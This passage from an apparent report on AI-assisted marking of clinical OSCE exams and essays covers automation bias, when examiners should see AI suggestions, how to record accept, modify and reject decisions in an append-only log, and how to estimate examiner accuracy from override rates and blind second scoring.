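Committing first does not guarantee independence either. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence with others who had it from the start. The physicians who diagnosed first converged strongly on the AI's answers. There were only five of them, all specialists, while the other group included residents, so the order may not be the cause. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the wider research fairly: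 committing first has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have, but three forcing measures failed in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence risk.

The extra step also takes time and tries examiners' patience. The evaluators in Ghana took 13% to 17% longer to grade assisted essays, and 26% longer when the grades disagreed. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the measures that most reduced over-reliance often frustrated people. An annoyed examiner can get around the step by entering any score first and then copying the suggestion.

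The evaluators knew when they opened an application whether GPT-4's grade would follow. When it would, they spent about 10% less time on their first reading, so their first score was independent of the suggestion but less careful than it would have been if no suggestion were coming. A team could partly avoid this by not telling examiners in advance which items will come with a suggestion.

It also makes sense to show suggestions only for items where the examiner and the software disagree. At the invented station above, an examiner with two minutes would then have 40 seconds for each of three disputed items instead of six seconds for each of 20. Errors that both make would stay hidden, however, so someone still has to score a sample of recordings blind.

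The AI's suggestion should also be independent of the examiner's judgment. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates that an AI system given a clinician's opinion can make errors by following it. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), the researchers erased the human scores and comments from the scripts before the AI graded them. An OSCE program should likewise finalize the AI's suggestion before the AI has access to the examiner's marks.

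### Checking after the examiner has finished

Examiners can also do all the marking themselves, with the software checking for mistakes afterwards. Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Action Assurance*, developed such a system at Oxford, and their study of examiners' errors is as useful as the software.

Final-year medical students treated a sick child in a 12-minute virtual reality scenario. They chose questions and actions from menus, so the platform logged what they did. Four clinical examiners each marked 30 students, which produced 120 transcripts. While watching, the examiners said aloud what they believed the student was doing. They then graded eight domains and the overall outcome, and explained their grades. A researcher compared the examiners' factual claims with a record of events compiled from the log and the video.

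Of the 120 transcripts, 73 (60.8%) contained at least one false claim. The 104 errors were split equally between two types. In one, the examiner described something that had never happened. For example, an examiner said that a student had requested a lumbar puncture and later marked the student down for it. In the other, the examiner attached a real action to the wrong person, such as by attributing the carer's words to the child.

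The researcher judged that 53 of the errors affected a grade. Correcting them changed the overall scores of 23 of the 30 students, lowering 20 and raising three. The cut score, set by borderline regression, fell from 46.3% to 45.2%, and one student moved from fail to pass. Examiners had mostly given other students too much credit, which had raised the cut score this student had to meet. One student is too few to establish how often this happens, and the size of the shift depends on the assumption that each error moved a domain grade by exactly one step on a three-point scale.

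The four examiners agreed well with one another despite these errors, at 0.65 to 0.86 on a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Double marking may therefore miss a grade based on a false memory, because the second examiner may agree with it.

The 60.8% figure comes from one scenario, four examiners and one annotator, so it should not be taken as the error rate of OSCE examiners in general. Examiners who have to talk while they watch may also make slips that they would not have written on a form. In addition, the study counted only claims that something had happened, so it did not count as an error an examiner's mistaken belief that a student had not asked about allergies.

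To find the errors automatically, one model built a timeline by matching the log to the video and identifying whom each action addressed. GPT-5.2 then extracted the examiner's claims from the transcript and compared them with the timeline. Of its flags, 69.9% were correct (precision), and it found 76.7% of the errors (recall). Rogers and colleagues also report 0.44 false flags per transcript, but the precision and recall imply only about 34 false flags in 120 transcripts, or 0.28 per transcript. A reviewer could manage either rate. If reviewers had acted on every correct flag, the share of transcripts without a factual error would have risen from 39.2% to 79.2%.

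The software was also instructed to ignore negative claims and criticisms of missed opportunities. It can therefore catch undeserved credit but not a question that the student asked and the examiner missed, which is the error most likely to fail a good candidate. A school that used the software alone would mostly lower students' marks.

An ordinary OSCE also has no log of the candidate's actions, so the software would have to infer them from sound and video. Its examiners tick boxes silently, so there are few spoken claims to check. The nearest equivalent would be to compare each mark with the transcript, which requires software that can score the item accurately.

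### Why examiners may accept only the flags that suit them

Examiners see a flag after they have committed to a score, and the flag marks that score as a mistake. Rogers and colleagues warn that examiners may accept flags that confirm their view and dismiss those that contradict it, which would defeat the purpose of the system.

Suppose an examiner considers one candidate strong and another weak, and has credited both with a question that neither asked. The software correctly flags both marks. The examiner removes the weak candidate's mark, because the flag fits their low opinion of that candidate, but keeps the strong candidate's mark, assuming that this candidate must have asked the question. The gap between the two scores is now one mark wider than it should be.

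The evaluators in Ghana were similarly selective. They revised about 62% of their grades when GPT-4 gave a lower one, but only about 23% when it gave a higher one. Some of this may have been sensible, because GPT-4 was usually generous and a low grade from it was a stronger sign that the evaluator had been too kind. But examiners who followed the same pattern in a licensing examination would lower marks much more readily than they raised them.

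It is better for a second examiner, who has no mistake to defend, to decide on each flag from the recording without knowing the first examiner's overall opinion of the candidate. It also helps if flags do not count against the examiner who made the error, because an examiner who expects to be ranked by upheld flags has good reason to contest them. Rogers and colleagues advise against using these records to manage an individual examiner's performance without consent and institutional oversight.

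### Live and recorded stations

At a live station, the examiner should score from the performance and submit the form before any suggestion appears. If suggestions arrive during the consultation, the examiner has to divide attention between the candidate and the screen. Once the candidate has left, there may be only two minutes until the next one, and reviewing even a few disagreements can take up all of that time. If the gaps are longer, suggestions can be shown as soon as the form is submitted, while the examiner still remembers the performance.

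Otherwise the flags have to wait until the end of the session. By then the examiner may have seen 30 more candidates who all asked about the same cough, and even a confident memory of this one is unreliable, so whoever settles the flag should replay the passage.

An examiner marking a recorded station has no next candidate waiting, so it is easier to score first and compare with the suggested scores afterwards. However, the examiner may skip between highlights instead of watching the whole recording. The program can withhold all highlights and suggestions until the recording has played to the end and the examiner has entered every score. This removes the easiest shortcut, though it cannot ensure that the examiner watches attentively. The school then has to pay for the full ten minutes of the examiner's time, plus any time spent on disagreements.

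### What the screen should show

FeedbackWriter is a good example of a marking screen that lets the marker edit the AI's judgement. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested it in an economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each criterion, GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences in the essay, judges whether the student has met the criterion, and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can move the highlight or reverse the judgement with a checkbox. The boxes for the final comment and score stay empty until the teaching assistant fills them.

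Across 703 essays, the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed 11.3%. They said they formed their own view before checking the AI's, but the program did not require this, and the AI's judgement was already on the screen. Grading took about as long as it did without AI.

A separate check suggests that the assistants missed some errors. An expert judged 60 of the essays on 35 criteria each, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert 84.6% of the time. The assistants flipped 11 of GPT-4o's judgements in every 100, so if about 15 were wrong, at least four errors remained. This estimate is rough because the expert and the assistants may have applied the criteria differently. Lu and colleagues instead cite the 88.7% as evidence of the AI's accuracy, although the assistants had seen its judgements.

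The wording of the criteria seems to have made a large difference to how often the assistants reversed judgements. On first drafts, they reversed 4.74 judgements per essay for the first assignment and 0.67 for the second, which had clearer and more finely divided criteria. Rewriting an ambiguous checklist item may help a team more than redesigning the screen.

**Evidence beside each item.** In FeedbackWriter, clicking a judgement brings up the sentences linked to it, and clicking a sentence brings up the judgement. An OSCE screen could link judgements to passages of the recording in the same way, starting playback a few seconds before the relevant words. The assistants moved a highlight only 11 times in the study, because correcting a highlight did not change the score. An examiner who leaves a highlight unchanged therefore may not have approved it as evidence.

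An uncertainty flag is more useful when it identifies what to replay, such as "poor audio from 4:10 to 4:25", than when it gives only a confidence figure, such as "72%". The absence of a flag can also mislead examiners. Suppose the software flags ten of 100 suggestions, and four of these are wrong, along with three of the other 90. An examiner who checks only the flagged items will miss three of the seven errors. The software may also be wrong without any sign of doubt, as when ChatGPT scored physical examinations that it could not see.

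**Reasons for a suggestion.** Written rationales are riskier than quotations, because a fluent argument can make a wrong score look right. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Checking a ten-second clip takes less effort than scoring unaided, but checking a paragraph on the candidate's rapport does not. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors routinely use such lists. In Ghana, the rationale made evaluators follow GPT-4 more often, but only on essays that applicants had written without AI. On balance, an OSCE screen should show the passage and the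 scoring rule, and leave the reasoning to the examiner.

Agreeing with the AI's suggestion should take the examiner exactly as much work as disagreeing, and no answer should be preselected. The simplest way to do this is to leave out the "accept" button. The examiner marks every item "done", "partly done" or "not done" with one tap, and the program then checks whether the choice matched the suggestion. FeedbackWriter follows this principle for comments and scores, but its checkbox shows the AI's judgement from the start. If the school wants written reasons, it should ask for them on a random sample of items, whether or not the examiner overrode the software.

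**Limits on bulk acceptance.** Some developers, including those at UT Southwestern, let examiners accept many scores at once. For high-stakes examinations, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the answers to which the AI gives full credit and saving human grading mainly for partial or ambiguous ones. That might work in chemistry, where a full-credit answer is usually easy to recognise. In an OSCE, it would accept every undeserved full mark, and in the study by Thomas and colleagues, ChatGPT gave nearly everyone full marks for the treatment plan.

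Another approach is to allow the software to grade in bulk only after it passes a check by the instructor. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (Mikhelson, 2026) describes this procedure for a typed examination called the Socratic Test. The instructor first scores the 20 responses that the AI rates as most ambiguous. The AI then scores 15 others, and the instructor marks "agree" or "disagree" for each. If the instructor disagrees with no more than one score, mass grading becomes available. Otherwise, the failed cases are added to the examples and the process repeats.

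Mikhelson regards this as mathematical proof of alignment, but 15 responses are weak evidence. Software that is wrong on one response in ten would pass the check about 55% of the time, even if the instructor spotted every error. The instructor also sees the AI's score before deciding whether to agree, and any deference to it makes a pass more likely. The system uses each later override as an example and regrades everybody, so one mistaken override can affect scores across the whole cohort.

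In a high-stakes OSCE, bulk acceptance is safe only for items that the examiner has already scored without seeing the software's suggestion, and only when the suggested score matches the examiner's. Making the examiner confirm those items again adds little.

### Choosing an arrangement for three kinds of score

For a factual checklist item, such as whether the candidate asked about a cough at night, the examiner should score first, and the software should show the passage it relied on only if it disagrees. The examiner may have been writing when the candidate asked, or the software may have misheard an accent. A short replay usually settles the disagreement, so the comparison is worth the time. At a busy live station, a second examiner can settle disagreements after the session. For a written note, it would be reasonable to show the evidence from the start and leave the score blank.

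A communication rating, such as a score from 1 to 5 for reaching a shared plan, needs more caution. The models that Geathers and colleagues tested did poorly on this item, and no single passage can prove that a candidate deserves a 3 or a 4. A suggested score would also anchor the examiner's judgement. Kubota and colleagues warn that automated scoring can overvalue what is easy to detect and undervalue tacit professional judgement. A program might count the times a candidate said "how does that sound?" without detecting that the candidate never waited for a reply. The software should therefore suggest no score. At a recorded station, the examiner could enter a rating, look at the passages where the candidate and patient discussed the plan, and then confirm or change it. At a live station, the examiner should rate unaided, and any money for checking would be better spent on a second human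 rater.

For a global rating at the borderline, the examiner should see no AI suggestion or AI-selected evidence before deciding, and the program should lock the rating once it is entered. If the software influenced the rating, the cut score would shift, which would affect other candidates too. The software can still check the facts behind the checklist or domain marks afterwards. In the Oxford study, none of the 53 errors that affected a grade concerned the global outcome, which is slight evidence that examiners' overall judgements hold up despite mistakes about details. If a correction casts doubt on a borderline rating, a second examiner should watch the whole recording and give a new rating without seeing the first one or anything from the software.

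## Recording accept, modify and reject decisions

Final scores alone can't show whether an examiner exercised any judgment, so the team needs a decision log that links each suggested score to its evidence, the examiner's response and the final score. The log is of little use unless examiners mean the same thing by "accept", "modify" and "reject", and ensuring that they do takes care.

### Defining the three decisions

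Roughly, an examiner accepts a suggestion by keeping it, modifies it by changing it, and rejects it by discarding it and scoring the item afresh. On a scale from 0 to 5, modifying and rejecting usually lead to different scores. Suppose the software suggests 4 for how the candidate explained the diagnosis. An examiner who finds the highlighted passage relevant but slightly weaker than a 4 modifies the score to 3. If the passage is about treatment instead, the examiner rejects the suggestion, watches the explanation of the diagnosis, and could give any score from 0 to 5.

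On a yes/no item, an examiner who modifies a suggested 1 and an examiner who rejects it can both only change it to 0, so the resulting score is the same. If examiners choose between the two labels by feel, differences in the log may reflect only how they use the words.

Kubota and colleagues ask raters to label every suggestion "accept", "modify" or "reject", but do not define the labels. In their short example, the software suggests that a candidate completed an item, but the rater sees no evidence of this and clicks "reject—no evidence". Another rater could reasonably have labelled the same change "modify".

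One solution is to let the evidence determine the label. The examiner enters a score and indicates whether the software found the right passage, or was right that there was none. The program then works out the label:

| What the examiner found | Score stays the same | Score changes |
|---|---|---|
| The software's evidence is right | Accept | Modify |
| The software's evidence is wrong or incomplete | Reject, and link the right evidence | Reject |
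| The examiner did not check the evidence | Accept, marked "unchecked" | Reject, marked "unchecked" |

Suppose the software gives a candidate credit for asking about night-time cough. If the candidate asked but talked over the answer, and the examiner sets the score to 0 for that reason, the label is "modify", because the software found the right moment but scored it too high. If the candidate asked only about daytime cough, the label is "reject". The final score is 0 either way, but the developers would have to fix different things.

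The software can also suggest the right score but cite the wrong evidence. For example, it might credit the candidate for asking about smoking but highlight a question about alcohol, when the candidate asked about smoking three minutes later. If the examiner clicks "accept", the log will show the wrong passage as approved by the examiner, and anyone who checks the mark later may conclude that the candidate didn't earn it. The examiner should reject the suggestion, link the later passage and enter the same score. Anyone who counts overrides must then separate the rejections that changed a score from those that didn't.

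Radiologists who review AI findings also need a way to record their decisions. IHE, an organisation that writes technical rules for exchanging medical data, has a trial specification for this, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025). It allows separate verdicts on a finding, its measurements and its outline, because an AI system can correctly find a nodule but outline it badly.

IHE also has a code, "added", for a result that the AI missed. Whether an examination needs this code depends on how the software treats an item for which it finds nothing. If it suggests "not done", the examiner can reject that suggestion when the software has missed a question. If it leaves the item blank, the examiner has no suggestion to reject and needs "added". Every item should have its own log entry, even when the software suggests nothing, because a blank could otherwise become a 0 without anyone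 having decided it.

Two other codes are worth borrowing. "Unassessed" means that nobody has assessed the result, and "unable to assess" means that somebody tried but can't tell whether it is right. If the microphone failed for 40 seconds, an examiner who has to choose between "done" and "not done" can only guess. With "unable to assess", the examiner can pass the item to the chief examiner.

Before the examination, the team can give several examiners the same 20 invented cases and compare their labels. Where the labels differ, the team should rewrite the rule before blaming the examiners.

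### Giving a reason

Kubota and colleagues propose a scheme in which raters can tag a response with a reason, such as "no supporting evidence", "wrong rubric mapping", "overstrict", or "language or cultural mismatch". "Wrong rubric mapping" would suit a real passage linked to the wrong item. Staff can count tags much more easily than they can analyse free text.

The examples include no tag for a suggested score that is too generous. A school should add one, along with tags for evidence the software missed and words it misheard. It should keep the list short, because an examiner in a hurry may pick whichever tag is at the top of a long menu.

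Because the tags are optional, examiners will probably tag the obvious errors and skip the debatable ones. If 60 of 200 overrides have a tag, and half of those tags are "wrong rubric mapping", it doesn't follow that half of all errors were of this type. Reasons collected for a random sample of items would be more representative.

The scheme stores each response with a link to the timed evidence and the version of the model or prompt, so staff can see whether an error became more common after a change. Kubota and colleagues would rather correct the prompts, the wording of the scoring form and the rules for extracting evidence than retrain the model, because staff can inspect and undo those corrections. For example, if examiners tag one item "overstrict" 30 times, staff might first check whether its scoring rule is clear.

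### How OASIS records a review

The OASIS platform at UT Southwestern gives each suggested score one of three states. A new score is "pending". It becomes "accepted" if an evaluator keeps it and "reviewed" if an evaluator overrides it, with a comment to explain the disagreement.

The label "reviewed" can mislead because it covers scores that evaluators modified or rejected, but not those they examined and kept. A board member who reads that 960 scores were "accepted" and 40 "reviewed" might well think that evaluators looked at only 40. Readers can also tell modifications from rejections only by the comment, since both have the same label.

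The platform keeps a thorough record of how the software arrived at a score. According to Shakur and colleagues, it stores the list of files it graded, a copy of the rubric, the prompts, the names of the model and its provider, and the model's output before and after formatting. It also stores links from each criterion to its source material and instructions for repeating the grading. A school could use this record to establish what the model received and produced, even months later.

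The record of what the evaluator did has less detail. Evaluators can filter the scores by case, type of material, score range, learner or status, and then accept many at once. Shakur and colleagues intend this for items on which confidence is high, but describe no separate mark for scores accepted in bulk. An "accepted" score may therefore be one that the evaluator checked against the recording or one that the evaluator never looked at. The stored times might reveal the difference, for example if 300 scores were accepted in the same second, but recording it directly would be far better.

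Shakur and colleagues estimate that the platform reduces manual grading effort by 95% to 97%, and attribute the saving to bulk acceptance combined with targeted overrides. If scoring a ten-minute recording by hand takes ten minutes, that reduction leaves 18 to 30 seconds, or 0.9 to 1.5 seconds for each of 20 items, which is too little time to replay a passage. If the estimate holds for recordings like this, evaluators can't have checked most of the accepted scores individually. Shakur and colleagues state that no score is final until an evaluator has reviewed it, but for some scores the evaluator may only have selected a group and pressed a button.

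If the record doesn't show which scores were accepted in bulk, a school can't tell a candidate whether anyone checked a particular item, and it will struggle to show the human involvement that data protection law may require. It also can't use the accepted scores as blind reference scores for a new model. If staff discover in June that the software has over-scored one item since March, they can't tell which accepted scores an examiner had verified, so they have to re-mark them all.

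IHE's workflow for monitoring AI performance has a similar flaw. Assessors document the incorrect findings, and every other finding automatically counts as accepted, whether or not anyone looked at it.

Elsewhere, though, IHE has a field that would help. It records the basis of an assessment: one person reviewed the result, several people did, or software compared the result with what one person had already reported. The last of these closely resembles an examiner who scores first and whose score then turns out to match the suggestion. An examination log could divide "accepted" along the same lines:

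- the examiner scored first, and the scores matched;
- the examiner checked the evidence and kept the suggestion;
- the examiner kept the suggestion without checking the evidence;
- the examiner accepted the suggestion in bulk.

When an examiner accepts scores in bulk, the log should also store the filter they used and the number of scores accepted, such as "all full marks at station 4, 212 scores".

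### The fields in each entry

A draft European standard for logging by AI systems, EN 18229-1, covers how to build the logs and which events deployers should monitor, according to VDE, the German electrical engineering association. A school still has to decide for itself what to record about its examiners. A full entry for one candidate and one item would contain:

| Field | What the log stores | Question it helps to settle |
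|---|---|---|
| Candidate and station | A code and the station number | Whose mark is it? |
| Item and rubric version | The wording and scoring rule in force | Which rule applied? |
| Model and prompt version | Names, versions and settings | Which other scores might have the same fault? |
| Suggested score | The score, or "no suggestion" | What would have counted if nobody had intervened? |
| Evidence location | Start, end, speaker and transcript | What should a second examiner replay? |
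| Examiner scored first | Yes or no, and the first score | What did the examiner think before seeing the suggestion? |
| Evidence opened | Yes or no, and seconds played | Did the examiner check the passage? |
| Decision | The label, and whether it was single or bulk | What did the examiner do with the suggestion? |
| Reason | A tag and any comment | What did the examiner think was wrong? |
| Final score | The score after the decision | Which score counts? |
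| Examiner | A code for the person who decided | Who can explain the mark? |
| Times | When the suggestion appeared and when the examiner decided | In what order did things happen, and how quickly? |
| Later changes | A link to the entry that this one replaces | Did anyone change the mark afterwards? |

Version numbers that staff update by hand are unreliable, because someone will eventually correct a word in the rubric and forget to change the number. OASIS avoids this by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the source changes. One hash combines the rubric, the recording and the prompt's identifier, and a second adds the names of the model and its provider. Staff can use these hashes to find every score that came from the old wording. The hashes would stay the same if a provider changed a model without renaming it, so the log also needs the date of each suggestion.

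A timestamp alone does not always identify the evidence. In the virtual reality examination that Rogers and colleagues studied, the platform logged a question about allergies in the same way whether the student had asked the child or the carer, although only the carer reported the child's penicillin allergy. The researchers had to add the missing names by hand from the videos. Any OSCE station with both a patient and a relative has this problem, so the log should record who was speaking and, where it affects the mark, to whom.

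The examiner's first score is probably the most valuable field, because it is the only direct evidence of what the examiner thought before seeing the suggestion. A program that overwrites it with the final score loses that evidence.

"Evidence opened" is weaker. It shows that a clip played and for how many seconds, but the examiner may have been looking elsewhere. "Not opened" isn't necessarily a fault, because an examiner at a live station who clearly heard the question and scored it at once has no need to replay it.

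IHE requires the software that records assessments to synchronise its clock, and examination software should do the same. If a tablet's clock is two minutes slow, an examiner who copied the suggestion may appear to have entered the score before the suggestion was on the screen. Even with accurate clocks, a long gap between a suggestion and a decision may mean that the examiner was thinking carefully or was doing something else.

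### One record from start to finish

Suppose a candidate sees a simulated patient with abdominal pain, and an examiner marks the recording two days later. The examiner watches all of it and scores the item "asks where the pain spreads" as 0. The program locks that score and only then shows the AI's suggested score of 1, with a passage at 02:14 as evidence.

The examiner plays the passage and hears "And where is the pain?", which is about the pain's location, not whether it spreads. The software has linked a real question to the wrong item. This doesn't yet justify a 0, because the candidate could have asked about spreading elsewhere. The examiner searches the transcript for "spread" and "radiate", finds nothing, and keeps the 0.

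Two weeks later, a second examiner marks the same recording as part of a routine check, without seeing the first examiner's score or the suggestion. At 06:31 the candidate asks, "Does it go anywhere else?" The second examiner sets 1, and then looks at the suggestion and the first entry. The log now contains two entries for the item:

| Field | First entry, 12 March | Second entry, 26 March |
|---|---|---|
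| Candidate and station | C417, station 5 | C417, station 5 |
| Item and rubric version | "Asks where the pain spreads", version 3 | The same |
| Model and prompt version | Model A, February release, prompt 12 | The same |
| Suggested score | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence location | 02:14, candidate to patient | 06:31, candidate to patient |
| Examiner scored first | Yes, 0 | Yes, 1 |
| Evidence opened | Yes, 12 seconds | Yes, 12 seconds |
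| Decision | Reject, single | Reject, single |
| Reason | Wrong rubric mapping | Wrong passage, question is at 06:31 |
| Final score | 0 | 1 |
| Examiner | E08 | E15 |
| Times | Shown 14:24:02, decided 14:24:31 | Shown 10:05:12, decided 10:05:40 |
| Later changes | None when written | Replaces the first entry |

The software suggested the correct score for the wrong reason. The first examiner was right to reject the passage but misjudged the score. A log containing only the suggested and final scores would show 1 for both, hiding the software's mistake and the examiner's disagreement.

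### Why nobody should overwrite an entry

In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or delete them. Anyone who corrects a mark adds a new entry linked to the old one, and the newest entry counts. If the second examiner had typed 1 over the 0, nobody could later tell that the mark had been 0 for two weeks, who changed it, or whether the change came before or after the results went out. The rule also protects the first examiner, since no one can alter a score and leave it under that examiner's name.

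Radiology archives that follow the IHE specification work in much the same way. When a radiologist has assessed a structured report from an AI system and confirmed at least one finding, the software creates a new version, even if the radiologist accepted everything. The new version contains the radiologist's name and organisation, the time, and a link to the previous version. The archive hides the old version and any rejected results so that no doctor uses them by mistake, but it doesn't erase them, and selected users can still open them to check quality.

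A school can let the marking program add entries to its database but not edit them. This stops examiners from overwriting entries, but a database administrator can usually still change them. To make such changes detectable, the program can include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An administrator could still recalculate every hash from there to the end of the log, so the program should send the latest hash each evening to someone outside the IT department, such as the secretary of the examination board.

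Scores can also change after they leave the log. Evaluators who use OASIS can export the final results to Excel, and a spreadsheet normally doesn't show that someone has retyped a number. Before confirming the results, the board should take them directly from the log or compare the spreadsheet with the log.

A school must eventually delete personal data, so even an append-only log is not permanent. When the retention period ends, the school can delete a whole examination's records and note that it has done so, without letting anyone remove individual entries. Until then, it should keep both the log and the recording, because an entry that refers to 02:14 is not much use without the recording.

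### Who may read it

Kubota and colleagues recommend giving people access according to their role, and collecting only what the assessment, feedback and improvement require. They don't specify who should see what. For a medical school, a sensible division might be:

- Station examiners see their own entries.
- A second examiner sees the recording, but no earlier score or suggestion until after scoring.
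- The chief examiner sees the whole log.
- The board sees summaries and the individual entries it has to rule on.
- The software supplier sees suggestions, final scores, reason tags and version numbers, without names or recordings.

The restriction on second examiners is meant more to prevent anchoring than to protect privacy. The log should also record who opened it. IHE requires software to be able to record an audit event when someone searches for or retrieves results.

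Candidates can still be identified after their names are replaced with codes. Kubota and colleagues point out that faces and voices identify people directly, and that rare scenarios, times and free-text notes can do so indirectly. Anyone with the examination timetable can work out who was at station 5 at 10:40. A comment such as "candidate felt faint and sat down" could identify someone to the whole year group. Before sharing data outside the school, staff should remove the comments and replace exact times with durations. Schools that want to compare error rates can each calculate their own figures and share only the totals, one of the options Kubota and colleagues suggest for work across borders.

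The log also poses a risk to examiners, because it records in detail how they work. Rogers and colleagues published the errors of their four examiners under the letters A to D, with the examiners' consent. Examiner A described 21 events that had not happened, and examiner B described four. But B credited real actions to the wrong person 19 times, compared with eight times for A. These counts could help each examiner improve, but they come from a single scenario, and a manager could easily mistake them for a fair ranking.

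Rogers and colleagues consider such records suitable for examiner development and for checking quality across a group. They call for consent before the records are used to manage individuals, but this may be weak protection, since an examiner who depends on the school for work can't easily refuse. Restraint is also practical, because examiners who think the school will judge them by how often they open the evidence can make that field worthless by opening every passage for one second.

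The school can't promise never to look at an individual examiner's entries, because it would have to act if, for example, someone accepted 600 scores in four minutes. It should tell examiners in advance what would lead it to look, who would look, and that the examiner concerned would see the entries and have a chance to explain them first.

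## Checking from the log whether examiners are judging

A board that opens the decision log will probably look first at the override rate, the share of suggested scores that examiners modified or rejected. Careful and careless examiners can produce the same rate, so a rate of 5% does not show that the examiners are using their authority or that the software is good.

### Two logs with the same override rate

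The override rate depends on three quantities: the share of suggestions that are wrong (e), the detection rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that examiners correct (d), and the share of right suggestions that they wrongly change (f). For yes/no items:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

share of final scores that are wrong = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the software makes 10,000 suggestions and 5% of them are wrong. Two invented groups of examiners could then leave these results:

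| | Careful examiners (d = 90%, f = 0.5%) | Careless examiners (d = 20%, f = 4.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 450 | 100 |
| Right suggestions wrongly changed | about 48 | 399 |
| Total overrides | about 498 | 499 |
| Wrong suggestions missed | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong final scores | about 98 | 799 |

The override rate is about 5% in both logs, but the second contains eight times as many wrong scores. The careless examiners would have left fewer wrong scores, 500, if they had accepted every suggested score.

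A target for the override rate is a bad idea because examiners who know that the school expects at least 3% can reach it by changing a few scores at random. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 5% to 2% over a year, the software may have improved or the examiners may have stopped checking its suggestions.

On items with partial credit, an examiner can override a wrong suggestion without correcting it, for example by changing a suggested 2 to a 1 when the candidate deserved 0. The team should count a wrong suggestion on these items as detected only if the final score is right.

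### Published override rates

One of the few detailed sets of override figures comes from a university course in numerical mathematics. *PyEvalAI* (Wandel, Stotko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI program that scores students' exercises and drafts feedback. Twenty volunteers submitted 277 solutions to practice tasks, and human tutors checked and corrected the AI's scores and feedback. The tutors kept both for 160 solutions (57.8%), changed only the score for 24 (8.7%), only the feedback for 22 (7.9%), and both for 71 (25.6%).

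The tutors overrode 95 of the 277 scores, or 34%. If all their changes were right, the software was wrong at least that often. It may have been wrong more often, because the tutors could see its scores and nobody scored the solutions blind.

Wandel and colleagues found a mean difference between AI and human scores of only −0.14% of the available marks, and they conclude that the AI matches human assessment very well on average. But the standard deviation was 20.73%, so large errors in both directions cancelled out, and an individual student's score could still be 20% too low.

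Other override rates in education range from 11.3% with FeedbackWriter to about 52% in Ghana. Ranking the graders by these figures would be wrong because the tasks and the quality of the suggestions also differed.

Override rates from clinical examinations are harder to find. UT Southwestern's platform has covered more than 3,000 learners, but Shakur and colleagues do not report its override rate. The rate would be 4% to 7% if their 93% to 96% agreement came from evaluators reviewing suggestions, but they don't say that it did. Thind and colleagues found little high-stakes use, so few other schools are likely to have such records yet.

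Even a published rate of 4% to 7% would not show how many errors the evaluators missed. Someone would have to score the same performances independently to find that out.

### Blind second scoring

The most direct way to estimate d and f is to have a second examiner score randomly chosen recordings without seeing the suggestions or the first examiner's marks. This resembles the blind scoring used to validate the software, except that it tests the examiners' final scores.

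Suppose the team draws 40 ten-minute recordings with 20 items each. A second examiner needs at least 6 hours 40 minutes to watch them. About 40 of the 800 suggestions will be wrong. The careful examiners in the table will have corrected about 36 of these, or 90% (95% interval roughly 77% to 96%). The careless examiners will have corrected about eight, or 20% (roughly 10% to 35%). These intervals don't overlap, so a day's work is enough to tell the two groups apart even though their override rates were identical.

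These intervals are calculated as if errors on different items were independent. In practice, errors tend to cluster, for instance because one microphone was bad or one examiner was tired, so the true uncertainty is larger. The team should spread the sample over stations, examiners and times of day.

Re-marking only the scores that examiners changed saves time and can expose bad overrides, but it cannot expose errors that examiners missed. If an examiner corrected only the 50 most obvious errors out of 500, every override would be correct, but 450 errors would remain in the results.

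Checking written work is faster but still takes time. The expert who checked 60 FeedbackWriter essays for Lu and colleagues needed more than 13 hours, or about 13 minutes per essay. A school could use the same procedure to test its examiners' marks on written notes.

The second examiner will also make mistakes, which can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the second examiner is wrong on 3% of items at random. Among the roughly 9,500 suggestions that the careful examiners accepted, this would produce about 284 false disagreements, far more than the 50 real errors. A team that always believed the second examiner would calculate a detection rate of 57% when the true rate was 90%.

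A third person, working blind, needs to settle disagreements between the first two examiners, as in validating the software. This will not reveal errors that those two share.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) shows how often a blind human score can be wrong. AlGhamdi teaches computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Sixty students agreed to let Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, grade their handwritten midterm exam, worth 20 marks. AlGhamdi had already graded 35 of the papers himself and recorded his scores separately.

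The main comparison used 20 of these papers, with 440 separate grades. The AI and the teacher differed by half a mark or more on 116 of them. (This count may not be exact, because the paper's table of results by question type also implies 116 mismatches, but out of 400 grades and after corrections.) AlGhamdi then compared the disputed answers with the marking scheme and resolved 19 grades:

- He raised eight of his own grades to match the AI's.
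- He overrode seven of the AI's grades.
- He confirmed one of his own grades against a higher one from the AI.
- He revised three of his own grades for a single drawing, on grounds that did not depend on the AI's grades.

Apart from the three drawing grades, he sided with the AI eight times and with himself eight times. If this had been a test of examiners who could see the AI's suggestions, a team that treated the blind grade as the truth would have faulted them for accepting eight correct grades.

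However, the even split is weak evidence about who is usually right, because the teacher was reviewing his own grades and knew which were the AI's. He also left nearly 100 disagreements unchanged because he did not find either grade clearly in error. The adjustments reduced the AI's average excess over his marks from 1.13 to 0.68, and the paper calculates its main agreement figures from the adjusted grades. The unadjusted 1.13 is the better guide for someone deciding whether to use the system. The excess was similar, at 1.18, on the other 15 papers, where he adjusted nothing.

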